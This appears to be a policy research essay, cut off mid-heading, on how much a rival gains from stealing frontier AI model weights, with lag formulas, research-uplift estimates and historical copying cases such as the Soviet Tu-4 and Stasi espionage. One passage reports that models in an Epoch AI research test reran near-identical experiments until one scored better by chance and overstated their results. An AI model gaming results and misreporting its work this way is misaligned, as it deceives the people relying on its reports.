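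Military and intelligence rivalry is more a matter of degree. If two states are trying to find hidden submarines or work out each other's plans, the one with a slightly worse model will do slightly worse, so moving from six months behind to one month behind is a real gain. But stealing a model once closes the gap only for a while. To stay close, a state needs continuing access to new models and enough chips to run them on a similar scale to its rival.

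The capability gap can be large even when the lag sounds short. In July 2026, UK AISI put the cyber lag of open-weight models at 4 to 7 months. That same month, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 against the best American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the American models averaged 76.2%. A state that relied on a model like Kimi K3 to protect its networks would face opponents whose models scored more than twice as high.

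Whether an older model is enough for hacking depends on the target. A hospital with old, unpatched software is about as hard to break into this year as last year, so a model that was good enough then is good enough now. But a company that uses the newest models to search its own software for flaws gets harder to attack with each new model, so an attacker needs to keep up with the frontier to keep attacking it.

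Toner has heard people argue from this that the frontier is what counts for misuse too, because a defender with a better model can always stop an attacker with a worse one, for instance by using one generation of models to block attacks from the previous generation. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. One reason for caution is that defenders have to act on what they discover. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, using flaws whose published fixes had not yet reached users. A more capable model on the defenders' side would have made no difference, because the developers had already found and fixed the flaws.

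Biology may be harder still for defenders. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. If attack is that much easier than defense, an old stolen model stays dangerous long after the leader has built better ones. Where defense does depend on AI, the defenders' lead is largest against individuals and smallest against well-resourced states. Even if both sides' models were equally good, a defender with more chips could run more copies.

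AISI reported in December 2026 that the gap between closed and open-weight models in hacking had "broadly held", while the level available to everyone had risen. Little had changed since July for a state trying to keep up with the leader, but a criminal who needed only the level of Mythos 5 could get it for free by the end of November.

### Is there money in stolen weights?

Banerjee doubts that a thief could make much money from a stolen model. The thief could sell access to it online, for example, but the victim could undercut the price. Open-weight models make this business even less attractive. AISI found that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was the weakest of these on that exercise, but a thief selling Opus to customers with easier work would be competing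 with a model about 70 times cheaper.

The other way is to sell the weights themselves. Banerjee expects that only countries in the race to build human-level AI would be interested. Even those countries would gain little from the weights if the best free model is close behind, and the weights reveal few of the developer's training methods.

A simple calculation shows how the length of the lag affects the price. A buyer would pay at most the monthly benefit of having the stolen model instead of the best free one, multiplied by the number of months before a free model equals it. To justify Banerjee's guess of $100 million, that benefit would have to be:

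| Model stolen | Months until a free equal | Benefit needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| A month after release, 4-month lag | 3 | $33 million |
| A month after release, 10-month lag | 9 | $11 million |
| Two months before release, 4-month lag | 6 | $17 million |
| Two months before release, 10-month lag | 12 | $8 million |

The four-month lag is Epoch AI's average for early 2026, and ten months is the upper end of the lags on private benchmarks. The buyer needs only a quarter as much monthly benefit in the longest case as in the shortest. So Banerjee's argument is convincing for a released model in a field where open-weight models follow closely, such as everyday coding. It is much weaker for an unreleased model, or for one far ahead of its predecessors in some field.

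The calculation leaves out the buyer's option to subscribe instead. Most companies can legally use a released model for much less than $100 million, so they would have no reason to buy stolen weights. The likely customers are those the developer won't serve, including anyone who wants a model without safeguards to use for hacking. A seller also can't easily sell the same weights to several rivals, since each is paying partly for an advantage over the others.

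Banerjee sees "decent value" in stealing an unreleased model, but mainly if it speeds up AI research. A few months' head start in research could help the thief build its own next model, so the advantage could outlast the stolen model.

### When a short lead has lasting effects

Other uses can also turn temporary access into a lasting advantage. Espionage is probably the clearest case. Nevo described the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019 and has been attributed by investigators to a Russian intelligence service. The hackers installed malicious software in more than 200 organizations and had about 14 months of undetected access. AI played no part in it. But suppose a stolen model gave a thief five months of early access, and the thief used it to break into a network on the last day. If the thief then stayed hidden for 14 months, they would still be reading documents 19 months after the theft,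 when the model was long out of date.

The same holds for some legitimate gains. If a country uses a stolen model to find and fix flaws in its own software, the flaws stay fixed, and a company that privately uses one to design a product keeps the design. Pilz and colleagues add that being first can bring advantages unrelated to performance, such as customers who find it inconvenient to switch. A thief would struggle to win customers this way with the model itself, because the developer might recognize it, but could do so with a product the model helped design.

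For these uses, the months of early access matter even if the thief then falls straight back to its old distance from the frontier. The benefit depends on whether the thief can finish something in that time that it couldn't have done with the models it already had.

The table shows what limits the value of a one-off theft for each use:

| Use | What limits the value | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on ordinary targets; weapons work | Time until an equal open-weight model appears | The job needs a fixed level, and open-weight models have no lasting safeguards |
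| Surveillance | The level of today's free models | They are probably good enough for much of the work |
| Attacks on a target that uses frontier models for defense | Capability gap to the defender's model | The target gets harder to attack as its models improve |
| Defending networks against a stronger state | Capability gap to the attacker's model | The attacker can find flaws that the defender's model misses |
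| Military and intelligence rivalry | Standing lag behind the rival | The rival keeps getting new models, so staying close takes continuing access |
| Trading and lawsuits | Time until competitors can use an equal model | Only an advantage over competitors pays, and they can subscribe to a released model |
| Selling online access | Prices of the victim and of open-weight models | The thief has fewer chips and higher costs |
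| Selling the weights | Time until an equal free model appears, and whether the buyer can subscribe | The buyer pays only for what it can't get legally or free |
| Espionage, repairs to one's own software, product design | Months of early access, plus how long the results last | The results can outlive the model's advantage |

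## Can stolen weights make the follower's own research faster?

AI research is the use of a stolen model that could turn a few months of early access into a lasting gain on the frontier. If the stolen model speeds up the follower's research, the follower's own models arrive ahead of schedule, and it can keep that gain after the stolen model is out of date. Otherwise, the follower ends up where it would have been without the theft.

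### How a temporary speed-up lowers the lag for good

As before, both sides normally progress at the same pace, and a follower L months behind steals a model that is d months old. At the normal pace, the follower's own models need L − d months to equal the stolen one.

Now suppose that using the stolen model multiplies the follower's overall rate of progress by m, the research uplift. The follower's own models then need only (L − d)/m months. After that the stolen model is no better than the follower's own, so the uplift ends and the follower returns to its normal pace. The time it has saved is

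lasting fall in the lag = (L − d)(1 − 1/m)

For a lag of six months and a month-old model, this gives:

| Research uplift m | Months until the follower's own models catch up | Lasting fall in the lag | New lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 5 | 0 | 6 months |
| 1.25 | 4 | 1 month | 5 months |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 5 | 1 | 4 months | 2 months |

However large m is, the new lag can't be less than d, because the uplift lasts only until the follower's own models reach the stolen model's level. One theft therefore can't put the follower ahead of the leader. If the follower steals a model two months before its release, d is −2, and an uplift of 5 cuts the lag by 6.4 months. That would put the follower slightly ahead of the public frontier, but still more than a month and a half behind the leader's internal models.

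If the follower can keep stealing models, even a modest uplift adds up. Suppose m is 1.25, and the follower steals another month-old model each time its own models catch up with the last one. Four thefts over about a year would cut its lag from six months to three. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because a stolen model helps less when the follower's own models are nearly as good. For the same reason, m must be an average over the whole catch-up period.

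### What has to be true for this to work

The uplift from stolen weights is the gain over the best model the follower could otherwise use. If the follower can subscribe to the same model, the theft adds little to its research. The Rundown AI points out that developers of frontier models can use them internally before releasing them. So theft should give the most uplift when the model is unreleased or the developer refuses to serve the follower.

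The follower also needs enough compute to run the model for all its researchers. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If 500 of the follower's researchers each used that much, the total would be $1.2 million a day, or about $180 million over five months. The heaviest users cost up to $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A follower with stolen weights wouldn't pay list prices, but it would need enough chips to run the model this much.

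If the follower takes those chips from its own experiments, the uplift shrinks. Suppose progress is proportional to the compute available for experiments. A follower that moves a fifth of that compute to running the stolen model then loses a fifth of its pace, which exactly cancels a 1.25x uplift.

Whether the head start lasts also depends on how the follower normally gets its methods. A follower that invents its own can keep a head start, because each new idea builds on the last. But if it mostly copies the leader's methods after some delay, it would have learned many of the same things a few months later anyway, and its lag would drift back towards the level that its shortage of chips implies. For such a follower, the formula gives an upper limit.

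### What the weights leave out

A follower that steals a finished model doesn't necessarily learn how to make the next one. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. A developer can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and the memories of its staff.

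The missing knowledge includes how the developer chose and cleaned its training data, which tasks it used for reinforcement learning, and in what order it trained the model. It also includes the developer's failed experiments. The finished model contains no record of them, so the thief may have to spend money ruling out the same ideas again.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen insights could save a rival years. They use the older estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, so a single insight that halves the compute is worth about eight months of ordinary algorithmic progress. The thief can also use the insight in every later model, whereas stolen weights belong to only one.

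Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Banerjee thinks weights reveal little beyond the model's architecture, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case a thief might get trade secrets by asking the model for them. A commenter on the post doubted that current models have seen such documents, but thought the weights might reveal some of the training data. Banerjee also expects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets too. In that case the thief's research would speed up a good deal, but mostly because of the secrets.

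Stolen weights save the thief a training run, but the run is a small part of the cost of research. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 12.3% of Z.ai's research compute spending. If Z.ai could skip those runs and spend the savings on its other research, it would have 14% more compute for that research.

### Distilling the stolen model and training it further

The follower can also distill the stolen model, training its own models on the outputs. Followers already do this to frontier models through ordinary access, but when they have the weights, the developer can't limit the number of requests, ban the account or hide the model's reasoning.

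The thief also gets more information from each answer. Before a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word it might use, such as 60% to "bank" and 30% to "shore". An ordinary customer sees only the word the model picked. Someone with the weights can train a student model on all the probabilities, so the student learns from one example what it would otherwise have to infer from many.

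The quantity of data is probably a smaller advantage. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1, far fewer than MiniMax has probably collected from Claude through ordinary access. A follower that already distills at that scale would gain mainly from better data and from access to models it couldn't otherwise use.

Distillation can also ease the thief's shortage of chips, because a smaller copy needs less compute to run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models they were distilled from, and in direct comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. But the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, and research may well depend on the skills that small models lose. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the same broad abilities.

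Alternatively, the thief can continue training the stolen model, without having to bring its own older models up to that level first. How much the extra training improves the model depends on whether the thief has a training method that the developer hadn't already used.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, shows how large the gain can be. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute assumes that OpenAI built it on the existing GPT-4o, and other developers took months to match o1. More of the same training may add much less. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an online post, identifies two pairs of models in a set of Anthropic's internal scores that seem to be different versions of the same underlying model. The versions in each pair were 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. This is weak evidence because the versions may have differed only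 slightly in training, but a thief without a new method should probably expect to gain weeks rather than many months from further training.

The follower will eventually need a new, larger model to build on, and it will have to train that model with its own chips and knowledge. Whether it reaches that point sooner depends mostly on how much research and engineering the stolen model can do.

### How good are frontier models at AI research?

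OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measured how the company's staff use AI agents. The Rundown AI reports that in October, without anyone stepping in, agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over, so the models may have improved less than these figures suggest.

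Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. Staff also complained about the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the report sampled, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

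In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested research ability more directly by asking two models to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the paper describing that technique. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and a strong baseline to improve on, but no internet access.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated the results in their write-ups. A thief using such a model would still need its own researchers to check everything.

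The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still failed to match its results. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the published method and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and dropped it after several bad results. This is a problem for Banerjee's idea of extracting trade secrets from a stolen model, because a model that has absorbed a method may still be unable to make it work.

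It was only one task, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

### Has AI research actually become faster?

The most detailed outside attempt to answer this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

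METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

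The estimate depends on which models are included. METR's figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are counted. dprkay argues that the scores also fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A larger model could have caused such a jump, with AI assistance causing only the milder acceleration afterwards.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a small piece of evidence that know-how is valuable, since the company evidently thinks rivals would gain from it even without the weights.

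In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

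OpenAI's evidence about its own pace is less direct. The Rundown AI notes that an earlier company report included no controlled comparison with competitors, and that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours required human intervention.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimization. It called this something of a puzzle, given how well AI had done on individual problems. Companies may be keeping their best discoveries to themselves, but the finding is still a reason to doubt the highest estimates.

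### Faster work and faster progress

These results conflict less than they seem to, because some of them measure how fast people work and others measure how fast models improve. A research project also includes time spent waiting for experiments, which a better programmer can't shorten much without more chips. If people's work takes up a share s of a project's time and AI makes that work k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by

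overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If the work takes up half of the project's time (s = 0.5) and AI makes that work five times faster, the project runs 1.67 times as fast. Even if the work were infinitely fast, the project's speed would only double.

OpenAI asked 101 people how many colleagues they would hypothetically give up in return for using frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the team. If that is a fair swap, 60 people with agents do the work of 100 without them, so k is roughly 1.67. If k applies to half of the research time, the overall speed-up is 1.25, which would give a thief a lasting gain of one month. Both the survey answer and the one-half share are uncertain, and people may misjudge how much a tool helps them.

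Raw measures of activity exaggerate the effect. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. Another online post, *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), notes that lines of code per person rose about eightfold in OpenAI's charts, while experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. The post takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic, arguing that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should have produced a similar speed-up.

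One would expect that pattern if chips limit the number of experiments. Even the earlier growth in experiments may have had little to do with agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but that available compute had also increased substantially. But a flat count of experiments doesn't rule out faster progress, because researchers can learn more from each experiment if agents help them choose and analyze it well.

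Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate over how much additional research labor would speed up AI progress is based on weaker data than most people realize. They want more experiments on the question.

A follower that steals the weights but has a tenth of the leader's compute probably spends more of its time waiting for experiments than the leader does, so the same improvement in its researchers' work would speed up its overall progress less.

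### How much would a thief gain today?

As a rough calculation from METR's estimates, if Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI by itself makes its research about 1.8 times as fast. Stolen weights would give the thief a smaller speedup than that, because it already has useful models that are about six months older.

OpenAI's agents completed half as many of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March as they did seven months later, so suppose that the older models provide half of the increase. The thief then goes from 1.4 to 1.8 times the old pace, an uplift of 1.29. With the same six-month lag and month-old model as before, the results are:

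| Leader's total speed-up | Part due to AI | Lasting fall in the lag if older models provide half the increase | If they provide none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.32× | 0.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 2× | 1.8× | 1.1 months | 2.2 months |
| 3× | 2.6× | 1.5 months | 3.1 months |

Some evidence supports the last column too. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. If that kind of help matters most, models six months old may provide much less than half of the benefit. The table also assumes that the thief can run as many agents per researcher as Anthropic does and has enough compute for the extra experiments, which isn't true of most followers. About one month is a reasonable guess for a single theft today, and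 it could easily be less.

Banerjee's skepticism is therefore mostly right for current models. Stolen weights reveal few research secrets, and the uplift from using the model is fairly small compared with the months of early access. But Banerjee also describes how theft could be very valuable if OpenAI had an unreleased model that made its AI research five times as fast. A thief could use the model to speed up its own research by the same factor, which Banerjee thinks would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leapfrog its rivals.

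A fivefold uplift would cut a six-month lag by four months if the thief took the model a month after release, and by 6.4 months if the thief took it two months before release. The leader would be using the model too, so a follower without it would quickly fall further behind. With the stolen weights, the follower could speed up its own research in the same way without first discovering how to build such a model. It would also matter less that weights don't reveal every method used to build the model, because a model that can do research could rediscover many of the missing ones.

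The follower would still need chips to speed up its research with stolen weights. In April, Epoch AI described the gains from AI in research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected this to change within a few years, with the largest benefit going to companies that can run the most copies of the best models. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could run far fewer automated researchers, and would have to divide those chips between the researchers and their experiments.

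## Did copying a leader's product close the gap in earlier technologies?

States have been copying each other's bombers, computers and fighter jets for decades, usually with some theft. In most cases the copier got the product years after the leader, which had something better by then. How well the copier did afterwards depended largely on what it had learned from making the copy.

### The Soviet copy of the B-29

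In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept them. Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to stop work on his own comparable bomber and copy the B-29 as fast as possible.

Some 900 factories and research institutes worked on the Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29. Soviet mills worked in metric units and didn't make sheet aluminum in the thicknesses the Americans used. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), the B-29 required a national revolution in engineering, materials, manufacturing and electronics, and so did the copy. Each bomber was the most expensive aviation project its country had undertaken.

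The Tu-4 first flew in May 1947, less than three years after the first B-29 landed in the Soviet Union. According to the aviation site MiGFlug's *Tupolev Tu-4*, the copy weighed barely 1% more than the original and entered large-scale service in 1949. The B-29 had been in combat since 1944, so the Soviet Union took about five years to match it, even with three originals to take apart. By 1949 the United States had the much larger B-36, which could fly between continents, and was testing a jet bomber, the B-47.

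What happened to the standing gap is less clear. The first flights of later bombers give a rough idea:

| American bomber | First flight | Soviet counterpart | First flight | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 | September 1942 | Tu-4 | May 1947 | 4 years 8 months |
| B-47 | December 1947 | Tu-16 | April 1952 | 4 years 4 months |
| B-52 | April 1952 | Tu-95 | November 1952 | 7 months |

The interval hardly changed for the first jets, then fell sharply for the long-range bombers. The last pair somewhat overstates Soviet progress, because the Tu-95 had propellers and the B-52 was a faster jet. Still, Tupolev's bureau designed all three Soviet aircraft, and Soviet industry plausibly learned how to build large modern bombers from the Tu-4. Copying doesn't explain all of the progress, since Soviet engineers also learned from captured German engineers and from jet engines that Britain sold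 them.

The Soviet Union needed an aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb to targets in Europe. The age of the Tu-4's design hardly mattered for this purpose, because the plane could do the job regardless of which aircraft the Americans were flying.

### Cloning the IBM System/360

IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs, in April 1964. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build their own compatible family.

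The working paper *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) cites historical research showing that East German experts had acquired and reverse engineered more than a dozen computers by 1970, including the IBM 360. By 1973, the state company Robotron was producing 80 to 100 computers a year. But IBM had already announced the 360's successor, the System/370, in 1970.

Critics often say the decision condemned the bloc to permanent imitation. Soviet engineers had their own designs, such as the fast BESM-6, and the new program took money and people from that work. Once the bloc's machines had to run IBM's software, its engineers also had to wait for IBM's next design before copying it.

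Compatibility itself probably didn't cause the lag. It gave the bloc access to a huge stock of existing programs that it would otherwise have had to write. Japanese companies also copied IBM's design, and in one case stole from IBM, without falling permanently behind. Fujitsu and Hitachi both built IBM-compatible computers, and by the early 1980s their best machines competed with IBM's. Hitachi pleaded guilty in an American court in 1983 to a conspiracy involving stolen IBM material.

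East Germany lacked Japan's advantage in making components. It began mass production of 16-bit microprocessors about seven and a half years after the United States. In the mid-1980s it paid Toshiba 25 million West German marks for the equipment and know-how to make a 256-kilobit memory chip. When Toshiba got nervous and asked for the designs to be destroyed, an East German agent destroyed copies and kept the originals. Each chip still cost more than 566 East German marks to make, when similar chips sold in Western Europe for the equivalent of 18 to 54. The factories couldn't keep their rooms clean enough, and shortages in the planned economy kept interrupting production.

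### Two decades of stolen secrets

The Tu-4 and the 360 were each a single product. East Germany also had something closer to continuing access, because its spies in the West delivered new technical information throughout the 1970s and 1980s. The Stasi, the East German security ministry, recorded each delivery in a database that survived the end of the regime by luck.

Glitz and Meyersson used this database to measure what the espionage was worth. It contains 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants. Stasi evaluators had described each piece with keywords, so the economists could assign most pieces to one or more of 16 industries. About 100,000 pieces concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

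For each industry, they estimated total factor productivity in East and West Germany, which is the output that the quantities of labor and capital don't account for. Then they tested whether the gap narrowed more in the three years after an industry received a lot of secrets. Their preferred estimate is

change in gap = −0.049 × secrets − 0.589 × gap + other factors

where "gap" is the natural logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity, and "secrets" is the number of pieces received over the previous three years per million euros of output. The other factors include patenting on each side, lasting differences between industries, and events that affected all industries in a given year.

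An increase of one standard deviation in the flow, or 1.4 pieces per million euros, narrowed the gap by about 7 percentage points on this logarithmic scale (0.049 × 1.4).

Glitz and Meyersson tested whether their result could be explained by the Stasi sending its spies to industries that were going to catch up anyway. One check used only the variation in the flow of information that came from informants already in place in 1970. Another looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave larger effects than the main estimate. They also tested whether East German espionage predicted productivity in 18 other developed countries, which shouldn't have benefited from it, and found no consistent relationship.

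East Germany's overall gain from espionage was modest. In 1989 West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry. Glitz and Meyersson estimated in a working paper that the ratio would have been about 3.1 without espionage. In the published version (2020), they put the effect about twice as high, estimating that East German productivity relative to the West would have been 13.3% lower without espionage, rather than about 6%.

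In electronics, a fast-moving field and the Stasi's main target, espionage slowed the growth of East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany but didn't close it. West German productivity was 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The working paper estimates that without espionage it would have been 6.6 times by 1989.

The equation also suggests what would have happened if the extra secrets had stopped. The second term, −0.589 × gap, means that when a gap is unusually small for its industry, about 59% of the difference disappears over the next three years. The table applies this to a flow one standard deviation above normal that lasts three years, and to one that never stops:

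| Years since the extra flow began | Gap narrower by, if it lasted three years | Gap narrower by, if it continued |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 9 | 2.8 points | 9.7 points |
| 12 | 1.2 points | 10.9 points |
| 15 | 0.5 points | 11.3 points |

A brief burst of espionage has almost no effect after 15 years, and even a continuing flow stops narrowing the gap at just under 12 points. Similarly, someone who repeatedly steals model weights stays closer to the frontier only while the thefts continue. The exact numbers deserve little confidence, because this calculation extends the published estimates further than Glitz and Meyersson do, and regressions of this kind tend to overstate how fast effects fade.

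### What espionage did to East Germany's own research

Industries that received more secrets filed fewer patents afterwards. By the working paper's estimate, an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of secrets reduced patent applications by 0.16 per million euros of output over the next three years, about half the East German average. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, partly because a company has less to patent when it uses somebody else's invention. But the result fits the worry that a follower with a good supply of stolen technology will neglect developing its own.

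Erik Meyersson drew a similar conclusion, calling espionage "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader". The website OODA Loop reproduced his remarks from a 2017 report in *Science*.

The historian Kristie Macrakis, who spent more than a decade studying Stasi databases, judged the program more harshly, arguing that it was ultimately a failure. Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off* (2017) nevertheless quotes her as welcoming the new study for putting numbers on her findings. In *Science and the Stasi* (2009), she wrote that the countries that succeed in the end are those that can absorb stolen ideas into their own research. She thought a scientific system that relied on copying would find it very hard to lead, especially in a field that moves as fast as computing.

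The two assessments are compatible because they use different standards. Glitz and Meyersson compare East Germany with how it would have done without spies, and by that standard the program's benefit far exceeded its cost. They estimate the benefit at about 4.6 billion euros in 1988 alone, while the foreign intelligence service reported an operating budget in the tens of millions of marks. Macrakis judges the program by whether it made East Germany a technological power, which it did not.

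Hipp, Jindra and Medase (2024), in *Overcoming barriers to technology transfer*, dispute some of Glitz and Meyersson's data. They object that the study used converted economic figures instead of the original ones and had to reconstruct the value of factories and machines from past investment. They also say the study counted patents only from the large state conglomerates, and so understated what East German patents contributed to productivity. If they are right, the research that espionage displaced was probably worth more than the study assumes, and the net gain from spying was smaller.

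Per piece of information, the stolen secrets had about 12 times as large an effect in the industries where East Germany was closest to West Germany as in those where it was furthest behind. In the industries where it was furthest behind, the effect wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. A likely reason is that engineers near the frontier could understand and use what they were given. On this evidence, an AI developer a few months behind the leader could do far more with stolen research secrets than one that is years behind.

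The quality of the stolen material also mattered. The Stasi rated only about 3% of assessed items "very valuable", but those had by far the largest estimated effect. Large amounts of stolen material may therefore be of little use if they don't include the few items the follower needs.

### Why China couldn't simply copy a stealth fighter

Copying may also fail to help followers larger and richer than East Germany, which was a small country with a failing economy. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money, even for a country with stolen designs. Many scholars of international relations have assumed the opposite, that rising powers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because they can use the leader's research without paying for it.

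Before the First World War, Germany set out to match HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship that had made earlier ones obsolete. The *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service by October 1909, less than three years later. China's effort to match American stealth fighters took much longer. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017.

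Much of the difficulty is making parts that work together reliably. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), a follow-up to the article, Gilli and Gilli note that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. They found China behind in engines, aerospace software and stealth. A drawing shows an engine's shape, but engineers must also know how to make its metal parts to the required standard, which they often learn only by failing repeatedly.

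An article in War on the Rocks makes the same point by quoting the former American defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

The comparison with Germany suggests that complexity is the cause, but doesn't establish it. Imperial Germany was already one of the world's leading industrial powers, while China started far behind the United States. The East German data show that followers near the frontier gain much more from stolen technology, which could explain much of the difference. The *Dreadnought* case also shows that quick imitation doesn't necessarily close a gap. Britain kept building new and better battleships, and still had the larger fleet when war broke out in 1914.

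Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh debated the argument with Gilli and Gilli in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal. More recent events also challenge the argument. The Spectator opinion piece *The frightening advance of China’s military capabilities* argues that China has caught up with the West in technology and even surpassed it. Its evidence includes an air battle between India and Pakistan, whose air force flies Chinese jets.

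If that is true, the title of Gilli and Gilli's article is out of date, but their argument may still be right. They deny that copying is a shortcut, but a country could still catch up through its own research and long practice. The J-20 came twelve years after the F-22, which is too long to call a shortcut, though nobody knows how long China would have needed without any stolen designs.

The United States became the world's industrial leader by illicitly taking inventions from Europe, according to a history of early American industry quoted by Glitz and Meyersson. But American agents in Britain were looking for skilled workers as well as machines. The workers knew how to run and maintain the machines, and American companies could build on that knowledge.

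### What is different about model weights

Every copier in these cases had to manufacture what it copied. The Soviet Union had three complete B-29s but still needed hundreds of factories and nearly three years to get one of its own into the air. Stolen model weights are a finished product that can be duplicated perfectly at almost no cost, and a thief with enough chips and the right software can have the model running within weeks. Predictions based on the history of weapons and computers would therefore overestimate how long a thief needs to match a past model.

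A better precedent for this is a sixth-century theft that Glitz and Meyersson mention. Two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China to the Byzantine Empire, probably hidden in bamboo canes. The Byzantines could breed silkworms without having to work out how to make them. Silk became one of their most profitable goods, and they could keep making it for centuries because it didn't quickly become obsolete.

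When copying is easy, a thief learns less that would help it keep up. Soviet engineers learned how to build big bombers because they had to build one. A developer that runs stolen weights skips the work that would have taught it to train such a model. The secrets East Germany collected were mostly documents and samples, which resemble stolen research notes more than stolen weights. They helped most where engineers already knew how to use them.

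Unlike a copied bomber, a stolen model can help with research on its successor. But the thief still has to supply the chips, as well as the training data and methods, of which the weights contain only traces.

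## What changes if frontier progress speeds up?

The calculations so far mostly assume that the leader advances at a steady pace, but its progress could speed up, especially if AI makes AI research faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that if progress is fast enough, a lead of a few months could let one AI project dominate the world. He later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

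### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

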